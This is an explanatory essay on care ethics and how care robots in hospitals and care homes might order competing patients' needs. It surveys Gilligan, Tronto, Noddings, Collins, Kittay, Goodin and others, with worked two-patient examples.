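# Care ethics and how machines should rank competing human needs

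## What does it mean for a machine to rank people's claims, and what is care ethics?

Care ethics is a family of moral theories that starts from relationships, people's dependence on one another and the work of meeting particular needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* credits its emergence as a distinct theory to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, who both wrote in the early 1980s. Later theorists have extended it from family life to bioethics, politics and international relations. Engineers now build care robots, which assist, monitor or keep company with patients, older people or disabled people. A care robot may serve a whole ward, but it can usually attend to only one person at a time, so others have to wait. Who should wait is a moral question, and care ethics seems a natural place to look for an answer because it grew out of reflection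 on looking after people.

### Two patients and one robot

Veljko Dubljević, who teaches in the Science, Technology & Society program at North Carolina State University, illustrates the problem with a care robot and two people who need medical help. One is unconscious and needs urgent care. The other needs help less urgently but demands that the robot treat him first. Dubljević asks which patient the robot assists first, and whether it should treat the unconscious patient at all, since that patient cannot consent. The example appears in the university's 2022 press release on his group's work, *Mathematical Formula Tackles Complex Moral Decision-Making in AI*.

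The hospital scene comes from the release. *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, the article behind it by Pflanzer, Traylor, Dubljević and colleagues (2022), raises the same two questions in a more drastic setting, a partly collapsed building where a small robot pulls people from the rubble. On what basis would the robot put one survivor ahead of another? How would society feel about a robot that could amputate an unconscious person's legs without consent? In the article's worked example, which is close to the hospital case, the robot finds one conscious person in severe pain with a trapped leg and one unconscious person with a bleeding head wound. But the robot gets both people out in all three outcomes the group scores. The outcomes differ only in whether it had consent to amputate and whether it went on to search for others. The article therefore contains a formula for scoring options, but no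 judgment about which of two patients should wait.

The release suggests that most people would accept a nurse's lie to a patient making obnoxious demands if the lie let the nurse treat someone in more urgent need. The example is about lying, but it assumes that the patient in more urgent need should come first. Few people would dispute that, at least when the difference in urgency is large and obvious.

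Consent is a harder question. Human staff ordinarily presume that an unconscious person would want emergency treatment, but that presumption does not settle every later decision. Pferdehirt (2026), in *Case Study*, describes a 61-year-old man, "Mr. Blake", still unconscious eight days after hospital staff put him on a breathing tube. He has no advance directive (a document that sets out a person's wishes about treatment beforehand) and no known friend or relative to speak for him, and the medical team disagrees about his care. For a robot, a rule about consent can also decide who is treated first. If its programmers forbid it to treat anyone who has not consented, it can only summon help for the unconscious patient, and the man who is shouting gets the treatment.

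Dubljević's group has since moved on to physical robots. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock, Lobaton and colleagues report a pilot study in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met Sava, a Pepper-type humanoid robot trained for conversation and emotional support. They argue that such robots need guidance on what to do when commands conflict and when to dispense medication that a patient has not requested. But their findings concern companionship and the danger of patronizing language, so the case of the two patients remains a thought experiment.

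### Claims, and rankings that nobody wrote

A claim is a person's need or demand that gives a machine, or the people who run it, a reason to attend to that person. The unconscious patient has a claim without voicing one. The other patient has a milder need, and he has also made a demand, which is at least a reason to find out what is wrong with him. A ranking is the order in which competing claims are met, whether someone wrote it down as a rule or it follows from how the system behaves.

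Ranking people's claims is different from ranking the people themselves. A robot that goes first to the patient who is closer to death ranks one need above another, and it would reverse the order if the patients' conditions were reversed. But ranking claims can easily turn into ranking people. In their accepted manuscript, Pflanzer and colleagues illustrate judgements about agents by asking whether a particular person is "more worth saving". The published article asks whether the person is "more virtuous". The second wording is milder, but a robot that went first to the more virtuous patient would still be ranking people.

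The designers of a hospital robot produce a ranking of patients' claims even if they never discuss priorities. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) describes a deliberately simple model in which three patients lie in three rooms joined by hallways. Each patient can send the robot requests, and the robot spends one unit of energy for every unit of distance it travels. If programmers told such a robot only to save its battery, it would tend to serve the nearest room first, and the patient at the far end would tend to wait longest, even though nobody had written down that the far room matters less.

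The same model includes a precaution against rewarding whoever is loudest. Each request has a priority, but the robot does not receive it, because patients might otherwise mark everything as top priority. Instead, the robot uses probability distributions over the tasks a request may stand for, which means it can miss an emergency. Suppose that four in ten of one patient's requests are urgent and only one in ten of another's. A robot that uses only those figures will go to the first patient even when the second is choking. An unconscious patient sends no request, so a system that acts only on requests will put that patient last. In Dubljević's case, the robot would go to the man making demands, although nobody decided that demands should count for so much.

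Other defaults rank people by who gives the order or by which order came first. In *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), a care robot interrupts its scheduled tasks when a caregiver assigns it an urgent one. In a scenario from *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (2024), a robot is refilling water for all the residents of a care home when a caregiver, called away to an emergency, tells it to let an anxious resident know that her shower will be late. The software must either make the anxious resident wait until the robot finishes its round or make the others wait for their water.

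People who live with these machines also have views about whose needs should come first. In interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), one care-home resident thought it fair to the others if the robot left a therapy session early to help people who needed it. That is a single opinion, but it comes from someone who might lose out as a result. Those who buy and run the robots seem less sure. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a literature review, lists whose interests should come first as one of the ethical questions, and reports that decision makers do not know whose interests to take into account.

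### Jake, Amy and the price of a drug

Care ethics entered psychology through a dispute about how to score children's answers to a moral problem. Lawrence Kohlberg, Gilligan's mentor at Harvard, had devised a series of dilemmas to measure moral development. In the best known, a man named Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his wife's life, the druggist refuses to lower the price, and the question is whether Heinz should steal it. In *Images of Relationship*, a reprinted chapter of her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, Gilligan (2005) compares the answers of two eleven-year-old classmates.

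Jake is sure that Heinz should steal the drug. He reasons that a human life is worth more than money, since the druggist can get his thousand dollars later from rich people with cancer, but Heinz can't get his wife back. He considers the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans" and expects a judge to reach the same result.

Amy thinks that Heinz should not steal the drug and that his wife should not die either. She says he could borrow the money. If he stole the drug, he might go to jail, and then his wife might get sicker again with nobody to get her more of it. She thinks Heinz and the druggist should talk until they find another way. As the interviewer keeps repeating the question, Amy grows less sure of herself. Kohlberg's scale has six stages and ends in principles of equality and reciprocity. Jake's answers fall between the third and fourth stages, and Amy's fall between the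 second and third.

Gilligan argues that the scale does not capture what Amy is doing. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should act, but Amy assumes he must, because his wife needs him to, and considers how. She sees a network of people who will go on depending on one another after the drug has run out, and she faults the druggist for failing to respond. As Gilligan reads him, Jake turns the quarrel into "an impersonal conflict of claims" and uses the logic of fairness to decide objectively who wins.

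Jake's procedure is nearly a specification that a programmer could work from, because it lists the claims, finds the more important value and serves it first. Amy's procedure doesn't produce a ranking, because she looks for options that the question left out. Faced with the two patients, she might have the robot call a nurse, tell the demanding man why he has to wait and ask him whether he can. On a staffed ward this is very likely the best advice, and a designer who thinks only about which patient to serve first will miss it. But it may not be enough at night, with one robot and no nurse in reach. Amy also accepts that talking can't resolve every choice. She says of her own decision to spend the summer at camp that "there's no way you can do both at once", so one has to decide and will never know how the other choice would have turned out.

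Gilligan writes that she picked Amy to bring out a problem of interpretation. She did not offer Amy and Jake as proof of how boys and girls differ in general, and two children could not prove that. Her work nonetheless set off a long search for sex differences. According to EBSCO's *Women's psychology according to Carol Gilligan* (2024), later studies indicate that the differences may be less pronounced than she first claimed. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto rejects the idea of a women's morality. She considers it empirically and historically inaccurate and politically unwise, since working-class people and people of colour also do a disproportionate share of caring. The contrast between Jake's and Amy's ways of handling a conflict still holds, because it does not depend on which sex uses each.

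### Tronto's four elements

Tronto's account of care is more practical than Gilligan's and easier to apply to a machine. Tronto argues that caring means reaching out to something other than oneself and that it implies action, so someone who claimed to care about world hunger but did nothing about it would not know what the word meant. She distinguishes four elements of good care, all of which bear on the two patients. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these elements can be read as stages, virtues or goals.

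Attentiveness is noticing a need, so the robot's sensors must detect the patient who makes no sound as well as the one who shouts. Responsibility is taking the need on, so the hospital that runs the robot has to answer for both patients, including whichever one the robot leaves waiting. Competence is meeting the need well, so if the robot can only stand beside an unconscious patient's bed, it should fetch someone who can help. Responsiveness is heeding how the person cared for responds. The demanding patient may reply that his chest hurts, which would change his place in the order, but the unconscious patient cannot correct the robot's mistakes.

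These elements already count against some rankings. A robot that serves the loudest patient first fails in attentiveness, and so does one that serves the nearest first, since distance has no connection with need. But the elements provide no way to compare people. Each describes good care for one person at a time, so the robot could do well on all four at one bedside while the patient in the next bed dies. The elements may even conflict. In this case, attentiveness directs the robot towards the silent patient, while responsiveness is easiest to practise with the patient who can talk. Care theorists have proposed orderings of their own, but no ordering can be derived from these elements alone.

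### An awkward source of rules

The older theories seem better suited to ranking claims. A utilitarian compares outcomes and counts everyone's welfare equally. If a ten-minute delay would deprive the unconscious patient of a one-in-five chance of survival but only annoy the other patient, the robot should go to the unconscious patient. A Kantian would ask what the robot's operators owe each person under rules that hold for everyone, and would probably send the robot to the same patient after considering consent. Both approaches are impartial, in that swapping the names on the two beds without changing the medical facts would not change the answer.

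A care ethicist would want to know more about the patients, such as whether one of them panics when left alone, or whether one has a daughter in the corridor and the other has nobody. In Dubljević's case, such facts will hardly outweigh the difference in urgency, and all three theorists will probably agree. They are more likely to disagree when the needs are similarly urgent. A care ethicist may then accept some partiality, which means giving more weight to some people's claims because of one's relationship to them. A utilitarian will allow this only where it does more good overall. Pflanzer and colleagues build their model on virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and consequentialism (the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs). They do not include care ethics, although some philosophers class care as a virtue.

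Care ethics is hard to turn into a ranking because many of its founders distrusted general rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noddings rejected universal principles for prescribing action and held that people must always apply care in context. A ranking in software is a very general rule, since programmers fix it before they know who the patients will be, and the same code may run on every ward. More data helps only up to a point. A robot that takes in forty facts about each patient still treats alike any two patients who match on all forty, while a carer of Noddings's kind would look for further differences between them. Tronto, interviewed in Parra Jounou and Tronto (2024), *Care ethics in theory and practice*, describes care as universal but also deeply personal, since each of us wants to receive and give it in a different way. She does not expect anyone to find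 a perfect form of care, and she asks citizens and leaders to be able to make judgements.

Care ethicists' distrust of principles can be overstated. Gilligan later argued that care and justice are compatible, and the philosopher Virginia Held considers liberal ideals of justice limited rather than flawed, which leaves room for rules that someone checks against the particular case. Whatever a nurse thinks of principles, when two patients call at once she has to go to one first, and so does a robot. If care ethicists say nothing about the order, the robot may simply follow whichever one uses the least battery.

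## How does care ethics order needs that cannot all be met?

Tronto accepts that her four elements are not enough to resolve conflicts between needs. "Care involves conflict", she writes, as quoted in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021). To resolve these conflicts, some other care theorists consider how close the carer's relationship is with each person in need, while others consider how badly each person needs help and who can give it. The difference matters for a robot because it has no family relationships, although engineers can equip it with sensors that detect some needs.

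### Noddings on relation and response

Noddings (1984) gave one of the earliest answers. In *An Ethic of Caring*, a chapter of her book *Caring*, she declines to arrange a carer's obligations into a list or hierarchy of principles. She argues that two predicaments look the same only after someone has removed the details that made them hard. But she does offer two criteria for what a carer owes.

Noddings gives two criteria for the obligation to care. The first is whether a relation with the other person exists or could exist now. If it does, and that person can respond to care, the obligation is absolute. The second is how far the relation could grow, which Noddings says puts obligations "into an order of priority". The more likely a fuller response is, and the sooner it will come, the more the carer owes. Noddings uses this to explain why people owe more to a human infant than to an animal,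 whose capacity to respond hardly changes, and why the obligation to a fetus grows as the pregnancy advances.

Both criteria rest on Noddings's idea that caring is complete only when the other person in some way receives it. She concludes that she has no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, since she could not complete that caring without abandoning people she already looks after, though she may still choose to help them. Engster (2004) collects objections to this view in *Care Ethics and Natural Law Theory*. Claudia Card objected that it makes our relationships with most people in the world ethically insignificant, and Tronto warned that such a view could become an excuse for everyone to attend only to their own affairs. Noddings later softened her view, and by 2002 she held that people who cannot care for distant others directly should work for social conditions in which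 somebody can.

On a hospital ward, a man shouting demands and an unconscious patient are both within the carer's reach, but they differ in how they can respond. The man has spoken to the carer, and Noddings says that a carer must respond to someone who has addressed her. He will also react immediately to being helped, whereas the unconscious patient may not react for days. Read strictly, Noddings's priority criterion therefore favours the man. Yet a few pages later, while discussing abortion, she states a rule meant for every kind of case, which is that the carer turns first to whoever is in "immediate pain or peril". Under that rule, the carer would go to the unconscious patient first.

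Noddings does not explain how the two statements fit together. Perhaps peril determines who comes first among people to whom one already owes care, while the capacity for response determines how much one owes to animals and embryos. This reading is more charitable and probably better. If the capacity for response also ranked people, a patient who will never wake would come after anyone who can still respond, which few nurses would accept.

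### Slote and Engster on nearness

Michael Slote treats care ethics as a kind of virtue ethics and bases it on empathy, whereas Noddings bases it on relation. On his account, an action is wrong if it shows a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. Even people with fully developed empathy feel more for a child drowning in front of them than for one they have only heard about, more for someone in danger now than for someone who will be in danger next year, and more for their families than for strangers. Slote takes these differences as a guide to the strength of our obligations, so walking past the drowning child is worse than failing to send money abroad, even if one child dies in each case.

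This amounts to ranking claims by how strongly a fully empathic person would feel them. The weakness of that ranking shows in a hospital, where a shouting man makes a stronger impression than a silent one. Slote can answer that mature empathy draws on understanding as well as on sight and hearing, so a nurse who understands head injuries will feel more for the silent patient. That is a fair answer, although it makes the ranking depend mostly on medical knowledge. It helps less if the silent patient is behind a closed door, because Slote's account then seems to give the visible patient some extra weight, even though the door does not change what either patient needs.

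In *Rethinking Care Theory* (2005), the political theorist Daniel Engster defines caring and argues for an obligation to care that does not depend on feeling. He reasons that everyone has depended on other people's care, so everyone owes care to others in need when able to give it. In his view, people should care for themselves first, then for people close to them, and then for those at a greater distance.

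This order rests on what Engster calls the principle of subsidiarity, which the philosopher Stephanie Collins quotes in *Care Ethics: The Four Key Claims*. Care should come from the most local and personal level that can provide it, and carers should where possible enable people to care for themselves. So Engster need not hold that a father's life is worth more than a stranger's. A daughter usually knows what her father can eat and when he is hiding pain, and if everyone began with those closest to them, most people would have someone to care for them.

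Engster's order tells each carer where to begin, but it helps much less in choosing between two people at the same distance from the carer, such as two patients on one ward. Only the part about self-help still applies. If the conscious man can reach his own glass of water, the robot should move the glass closer and go to the other bed.

### Collins on dependency

Collins (2015), in *The Core of Care Ethics*, tries to state the whole theory in one sentence: dependency relationships generate responsibilities. An agent has a responsibility to another person when three conditions hold:

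1. The person has an important interest that nobody has fulfilled.
2. The agent is sufficiently capable of fulfilling it.
3. The agent's most effective way of fulfilling it would not cost too much.

The responsibility is stronger if the agent could also do this with less burden than anyone else. It doesn't require affection or a shared past. Like Robert Goodin's better-known principle of protecting the vulnerable, this principle bases responsibility on who is in a position to help. If the robot on the ward is the only help in reach, its operators have a responsibility to both patients.

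The robot still has two responsibilities, and their order depends on their strength. Collins holds that the strength of the demand to perform a caring action is a function of three things, *S = f(i, p, n)*: the value of the carer's intention (*i*), the likelihood that the action will fulfil the interest (*p*), and how far the interest counts as a need (*n*). She does not say what *f* is. A robot presumably has no intentions of the relevant sort, so *i* would be the same for both patients and could not affect their order.

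The simplest way to combine the other two factors is to multiply them. Suppose that stopping a head wound from bleeding scores 10 for need and a drink of water scores 1. If the robot has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the bleeding and a 95 per cent chance of delivering the water, the products are 3 and 0.95, and the robot treats the wound first. If its chance of stopping the bleeding is only 5 per cent, the product for the wound falls to 0.5 and the water comes first. Most people would find this monstrous and would rightly say that the scale is wrong, because a life is worth far more than ten drinks. But the ranking then depends on the choice of scale, and Collins does not supply one.

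Her condition about costs works better. Suppose a nurse at the desk can bring the water as easily as the robot can, but nobody else is close enough to help the unconscious patient. The robot's operators then have a weightier responsibility to the unconscious patient than to the man who wants water, and nobody has to assign a numerical value to a life to reach that conclusion. Because the condition concerns how work is divided among helpers, it suggests that a designer should ask who else is on the ward before asking which patient the robot should prioritize.

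In his review of *The Core of Care Ethics*, Engster says he thinks Collins's theory demands too much. He imagines that a neighbour's child asks him one morning for a lift to church because her mother has gone to work. He had planned only to watch sport on television, his car is working, and he is probably the person best placed to help. Collins counts such interests among those that care can serve, so Engster would seem to have a duty to drive her. He thinks it would be nice to do so but doubts that it is a duty. The objection is less about how to order claims, since Collins already ranks needs above other wishes. It is more serious for a machine, which does not get tired and has no plans of its own to give up. If almost no request is too burdensome for the machine, its operators owe help with nearly every wish on the ward, and there will always be more requests waiting.

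### Too little time, and the carer's own claim

The political philosopher Diemut Bubeck holds that carers need principles when they have more people to look after than they have time for. She names two: reducing harm and caring equally for those in their charge.

A nurse has six patients and one free hour. Strict equality would give each patient ten minutes, but one needs 35 minutes of work on a wound that will otherwise become infected, while the other five would like a wash and some conversation. A nurse who puts harm first treats the wound, then applies equality to the remaining 25 minutes by giving each of the others five, rather than spending all 25 with the patient the nurse likes best. The two principles can conflict over a longer period. If someone has an infected wound every night, the healthiest patients may go without company all week, and at some point their loneliness becomes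 a harm too. Bubeck's principles don't specify when that happens, but they give the carer a reason to watch for it.

Engster reports that Bubeck also thought the picture of the selfless carer is central to women's exploitation as carers, because it gives a woman who is looking after everyone else no grounds for complaint. Eva Kittay builds her theory around this problem. A mother with a newborn cannot easily earn a living, so she depends on a partner, an employer or the state. Caring for a dependent person has made her dependent too, and she acquires claims of her own.

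Kittay calls her answer the principle of *doulia*, after the doula, who assists a new mother while the mother looks after her child. She argues that because we all needed care to survive and thrive, we should provide conditions in which others, including carers, can receive it. She faulted the American family leave law of 1993 because it provided only unpaid leave, exempted employers with fewer than 50 workers and defined the family narrowly. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, she describes people without disabilities as only "temporarily abled" and seeks a society in which both carers and the people they care for can live fulfilling lives.

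Kittay's argument adds the caregiver to the two-patient case. Suppose the night nurse is lifting a heavy patient alone and asks the robot to take half the weight, just as another patient rings for a blanket. A system that sorts patients by urgency would leave the nurse out. On Kittay's view she has a claim too, and a back injury is worse than a few minutes of cold. Her claim does not depend only on her usefulness to the patients, so the injury would count even if the hospital could replace her by morning.

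Virginia Held assigns care and justice to different domains instead of looking for one principle to cover every case. Justice should have priority in courts and in the distribution of public resources, and care should have priority among family and friends, though each has some place in the other's domain. Hospitals involve both, since sitting with a frightened patient is a matter of care and deciding how many nurses his ward gets is a matter of justice. When two patients need the same robot, Held's division would plausibly leave the order to justice, while care would govern how staff treat whoever has to wait. This arrangement is sensible, but it means that the ranking comes from another theory and not from care ethics itself.

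### Mature care on a full ward

Some nursing ethicists have asked whether care ethics helps nurses, who face this problem on every shift. Much of the discussion concerns "mature care", an idea that goes back to Gilligan's account of moral development. A mature carer weighs her own interests along with those of the people she looks after, without sacrificing herself or putting herself first. Collins also uses the idea to answer the complaint that her theory demands too much.

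Per Nortvedt, Marita Nordhaug and their colleagues in Norway have questioned how well mature care suits professional relationships and setting priorities. A balance between the needs of one nurse and one patient leaves out the other patients. A nurse might protect her own energy and listen well to the woman in bed four, yet still fail the man in bed nine, whom she has not visited since noon.

Nortvedt and his colleagues defend a moderate partiality. A nurse's relationship with the patients in her charge gives her some reason to do more for them than a strictly impartial observer would recommend, but urgency and fair distribution set limits. Suppose she is telling a patient that his cancer has returned when another patient rings. She may stay until he has finished his questions if the other patient wants an extra pillow, but she has to go if that patient cannot breathe. Most experienced nurses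 would probably do the same without any theory, but the theory gives a reason for staying when the request is for a pillow. Leaving a man in the middle of that conversation wrongs him, even if an observer who counted minutes would see two people each waiting for attention.

Collins argues that a nurse dividing her time among patients may have to put sympathy aside for a while to do what is best overall. Sympathy means taking up another person's view of the situation, and taking up one patient's view makes it hard to consider the others. But a nurse who never felt sympathy at the bedside might misjudge what each patient needs, so Collins thinks nurses need both sympathy and the ability to set it aside.

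### Where the theories disagree about the two patients

The theories hardly differ on the original case and disagree only when it is altered. Noddings gives priority to whoever is in danger, Slote's informed empathy favours the person with the more serious injury, Collins ranks the greater need higher, and Bubeck wants to reduce harm. Engster's outward order does not settle the case, but nothing in it favours the man who is shouting.

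If the unconscious patient is almost certain to die whatever anyone does, and the robot could relieve the conscious man's severe pain by bringing medication, Bubeck's concern with harm now favours the man in pain, because his is the harm someone can still prevent. Collins would probably agree, since the likelihood of success is one of her three factors. Noddings is harder to place because her phrase covers both the dying patient's immediate peril and the other man's immediate pain. Her priority criterion would break the tie in favour of the man who can respond, which looks acceptable here, mostly because the robot can still relieve his pain. Slote's view depends on whether a fully empathic person is moved more by the graver plight or by the one she can relieve, and people who seem equally empathic differ about that.

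Suppose both patients are conscious and in similar pain. One has been on the ward for three weeks, and the staff know his children's names. The other arrived an hour ago. Slote's nurse will feel more for the familiar patient and may go to him first. Moderate partiality allows her to do so if he is in her charge and the newcomer is in someone else's. Bubeck's principle of equal care forbids putting him first for that reason when both are in her charge, and would have her take turns or go to whoever has waited longer. Collins asks what the relationship is worth to the people in it. The familiar patient has a slightly stronger claim if he is calmer when this nurse comes, because he then gains something from her visit that the newcomer would not, but his claim is barely stronger if the familiarity only makes her work more pleasant.

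The theories disagree again when staff know of one patient only through an alarm. For Bubeck and Collins, an alarm that reliably signals a need gives staff as much reason to respond as a groan does. For Slote it gives less, unless training has taught the nurse to react to the alarm as if it were a groan. Robots will often learn of needs through such signals, so an account that gives less weight to suffering that is out of sight suits them badly.

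### Could a robot inherit someone's partiality?

Each defence of partiality starts from a bond, such as the one that leads a mother to go to her own child or a nurse to stay with the patient she has sat beside all week. A robot has no bonds of that kind, but it might take on the partiality of the person it serves, as people do when they act on someone else's behalf. Otherwise, its lack of bonds might suggest that it should be strictly impartial.

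Pirni and colleagues ask whom a care robot should save if its owner, a patient, is expecting guests when a fire breaks out in the kitchen and spreads to other rooms. They think it morally fitting for the robot to take a general point of view, which counts everyone's wellbeing, including the owner's. But they note that people may lose interest in robots that protect everybody, which could slow their adoption. They would like designers to consider both the owner's interests and the general interest, but they admit that there is no single way to balance the two.

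The worry about adoption shows what buyers want, but not what they are entitled to. A private nurse's employer is entitled to most of her working day, so she owes it to him to bring his lunch before she helps his guest find a coat. But in a fire, her contract does not entitle her to pass by the guest to rescue her employer first. We would understand if a son saved his father first, because of their family bond, but the nurse is bound to her employer only by a job. A robot that someone has bought is far more like the nurse than the son, so it seems that it may favour its owner in ordinary service but not in rescue.

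The idea runs into a further problem in a hospital. Suppose each of the two patients has a daughter who rightly wants her own father to come first. If a robot inherited both preferences, they would be equally strong and cancel out. If it inherited only the preferences of relatives who are present, the patient without visitors would come last, even though he may need help most. Inheriting the hospital's own partiality would not settle the order either. A hospital may put its patients before the general public, and a ward may put its patients before those of the next ward, but neither should favor one patient in a ward over another because staff like him more.

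What patients feel can also be a reason for partiality. Collins holds that a relationship matters because of its value to the people in it, and she allows that value to only one side can be a reason to form one. A resident with dementia, for example, may settle only when a familiar robot is in the room. Only the resident benefits, but that gives the staff a reason to send that robot to her and a different one to her neighbour. This partiality is for the sake of the person cared for and does not require the machine to feel anything. It would still be wrong to let her comfort delay help for a neighbour who has fallen.

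A dispute about why anyone owes care at all underlies the question of which needs come first. In *Why Do We Owe Duties to Care?*, Chadha-Sridhar separates voluntarist accounts, on which a duty to care arises because the carer has taken it on, from non-voluntarist ones, and argues that the voluntarist accounts are misguided. A robot takes on no duties, so on a voluntarist account the duty would have to belong to the hospital, which admitted both patients on the same terms. Miller (2005) objects that care ethicists tend to assume that people will respond to need, although many are indifferent to it. She wants a universal duty to care that holds regardless of feeling. If she is right, the hospital owes care to the man in bed nine even if neither its managers nor its machines feel anything for him.

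### No ranking, or only favouritism

Critics object that care ethics leaves a carer no way to choose between two people if she attends only to the particular person in front of her, and that it endorses favouritism if she is meant to choose by closeness. Both faults would be serious in a hospital, because staff would have either no policy or one they could not defend to the patient who waited.

Held rejects the first charge. "To argue that no two cases are ever alike is to invite moral chaos", she wrote in 1987, in a line Collins quotes with approval. Collins adds that carers already compare cases. A nurse who feels equal sympathy for two people asks what she did the last time something similar happened, and to find that earlier case she has to pick out features it shares with the present one. She is relying on something general, whether or not she calls it a principle. Kittay's principle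 of social responsibility for care is general too. Under it, each person should receive care according to need and give it according to capacity, with institutions supporting those who provide it.

Bubeck answers the charge of favouritism most directly, by requiring carers to reduce harm and to care equally for those in their charge. A carer therefore cannot give her favourites the best of her time and attention. Collins thinks we have stronger duties to people close to us, but she bases those duties on the relationship's value to the people in it. An abusive marriage therefore does not deserve protection merely because it is a marriage, and a valuable relationship with a distant stranger, perhaps through an institution, can also create duties.

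Noddings offers a different safeguard in her later work. According to Engster, she argues that policy should reject any rule that stops people in responsible positions from responding with care to those who plead for it or obviously need it. She wants judges to be free of mandatory sentences and social workers to be free to adjust deadlines and amounts within limits. This discretion protects people the rule-writer did not foresee. It also lets biased officials act on their bias, a risk Noddings discusses less than her critics would like. Letting staff override a rule if they record why would keep much of what she wants with less risk.

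These replies answer the charge that care ethics cannot rank needs, but they make it harder to distinguish from its rivals. A utilitarian or a Kantian could, with a few amendments, also accept harm, need, the chance of success and equal treatment as considerations. Engster points out that utilitarians such as Peter Singer and Robert Goodin already rely on a principle much like Collins's, and Collins herself suspects that "many more of us are care ethicists than we think". This overlap could mean that care ethics has succeeded or that it is no longer a distinct theory. Engster doubts that every form of care ethics needs a principle at its core. Even so, most impartial lists of competing claims would leave out Kittay's nurse and the wrong done to a man whom staff abandon halfway through giving him bad news. Care ethics therefore helps more with identifying claims than with ranking them.

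Some partiality is still justified. Collins imagines a man who lives near his lonely mother's rest home and never visits her. Almost everyone thinks he owes her more than he owes the other lonely residents, and nobody accuses a son who does visit of favouritism. The residents without visitors may have a complaint against the home, which took them all in, but not against the son. If the home buys a companion robot that spends its afternoons with one resident, the others can complain about that too, and the home cannot point to a family tie, as the son can, to justify it.

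## Should the most vulnerable person come first?

A care home that sends its only companion robot to one resident every afternoon could defend the choice by saying she is the most vulnerable person in the building. Most people would accept that reason if the home could explain what it means. Vulnerability is exposure to harm, and theorists use the word in two senses. In one sense everyone is vulnerable, because everyone can fall ill and depends on other people at some point. In the other, some people are more exposed than the rest. Only this greater exposure could justify putting one resident ahead of another, and the home would have to say what harm she is exposed to and who could prevent it.

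### Goodin on who depends on whom

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin argues that our duties to family, friends and clients arise because they depend on what we do. Most people think they owe more to them than to strangers because they have taken on commitments to them, but Goodin writes that many duties are "things that just happen to you" (quoted in Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds, *Vulnerability*, 2014). On his principle, the more an agent's choices can affect someone's interests, the stronger the agent's responsibility to protect those interests. Strangers can depend on us too, so he concludes that a state's welfare services are morally on a par with the help people give their own families.

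Goodin holds that people are always vulnerable to particular agents and with respect to particular threats, which include neglect as well as attack. The blog essay *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes him as saying that the crucial factor in giving a particular agent a duty is that agent's "special ability to help". The essay's own example is an airline passenger who stops breathing. Someone aboard who has learned resuscitation has a stronger duty to revive him than a philosopher who has not, although both can see that he needs help.

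Ranking people by their exposure to a robot's choices differs from ranking them by severity. Severity depends only on the patient's condition, whereas exposure also depends on what the robot can do and who else is near. A simple formula, which is not Goodin's, illustrates the difference. Each claim's score is the harm that neglect would cause, from 0 to 10, multiplied by the share of that harm that only the robot can avert. Suppose an unconscious patient would suffer harm of 9 if nobody came, but a nearby nurse would prevent 70 per cent of it. The other 30 per cent would happen before she reached the bed. A less ill patient down the corridor would suffer harm of 4 and has nobody else. The unconscious patient's claim scores 2.7 and the other patient's scores 4.

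| Patient | Harm from neglect | Share only the robot can avert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, nurse close by | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Less ill, nobody else near | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Unconscious, nurse fails to come half the time | 9 | 0.65 | 5.85 |

The robot should go to the unconscious patient if it ranks patients by severity, because that patient scores 9 and the less ill patient scores 4. The less ill patient comes first if it ranks them by exposure to the robot, with 4.0 against 2.7. Each exposure score is the harm that would follow if the robot went to the other bed, so going to the less ill patient results in less harm.

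But suppose the nurse fails to come half the time. When she fails, only the robot can avert the harm. The share becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.65 and the score 5.85, which puts the unconscious patient first again. The order changes once she fails slightly more than one time in five. So a robot with perfect knowledge of both patients could still choose wrongly if it relied on a rota that the staff do not follow.

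The order also depends on the scale, as it does in Collins's account of dependency. If the unconscious patient's possible death counts as 90 instead of 9, the nurse would have to prevent more than 95 per cent of the harm before the robot could go elsewhere. The example is more convincing when the two harms are of the same kind, such as two patients in pain. Goodin says his principle is above all an argument for helping people in dire need, but Mackenzie and colleagues complain that he explains little about which needs are vital.

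A patient who will die whatever anyone does has a share of zero for the harm of death. Goodin remarks that it would be odd to call a condemned man merely vulnerable to the hangman, since the harm is inevitable. But the dying patient could still suffer pain or die alone, and the robot may be able to bring medication or fetch someone to sit with him.

The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker has questioned where such exposure comes from. As Susan Dodds explains in her chapter of *Vulnerability*, Walker distinguishes people whom somebody could help from people who already depend on a particular person. Goodin's most persuasive examples, such as parents and children, involve dependence that social arrangements have already created. His principle alone does not determine which of the many people able to help a distant stranger must do so. On a ward this gap hardly matters, because the hospital has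 assigned the robot to certain beds.

Walker also argues that assigning responsibility can itself make people vulnerable. Suppose a manager moves the night nurse to another floor because the ward now has a robot. The unconscious patient's share rises from 0.3 to 1.0, and the patient's score rises from 2.7 to 9, although the patient is no sicker than before. The robot should now go to that patient first. But the less ill patient waits because of the manager's decision, which nobody could learn from the scores.

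The same calculation can penalise people who help. If a daughter sits with her father every evening, he depends less on the robot to prevent harm, so the robot comes to him later and she does more of the lifting. Mackenzie and colleagues note that feminist theorists warn against perpetuating historically unjust distributions of caring work, and this rule could do that unintentionally. A fairer score would count only the help that other people can reasonably give. If the daughter has been lifting her father since six in the morning, the home should not count on her to continue.

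### Fineman's objection to vulnerable groups

The legal theorist Martha Fineman starts from the vulnerability that everyone shares, which she calls "a universal, inevitable, enduring aspect of the human condition". This vulnerability is constant, whereas dependence comes and goes, since an infant needs others for nearly everything and a healthy adult for much less. Her main criticism is that liberal legal theory takes the self-sufficient adult as its model. Lawmakers who assume that people are self-sufficient will tend to blame those in need for wasting their opportunities. If they assume instead that people are vulnerable, they have to ask what institutions did to protect people and whom they left out.

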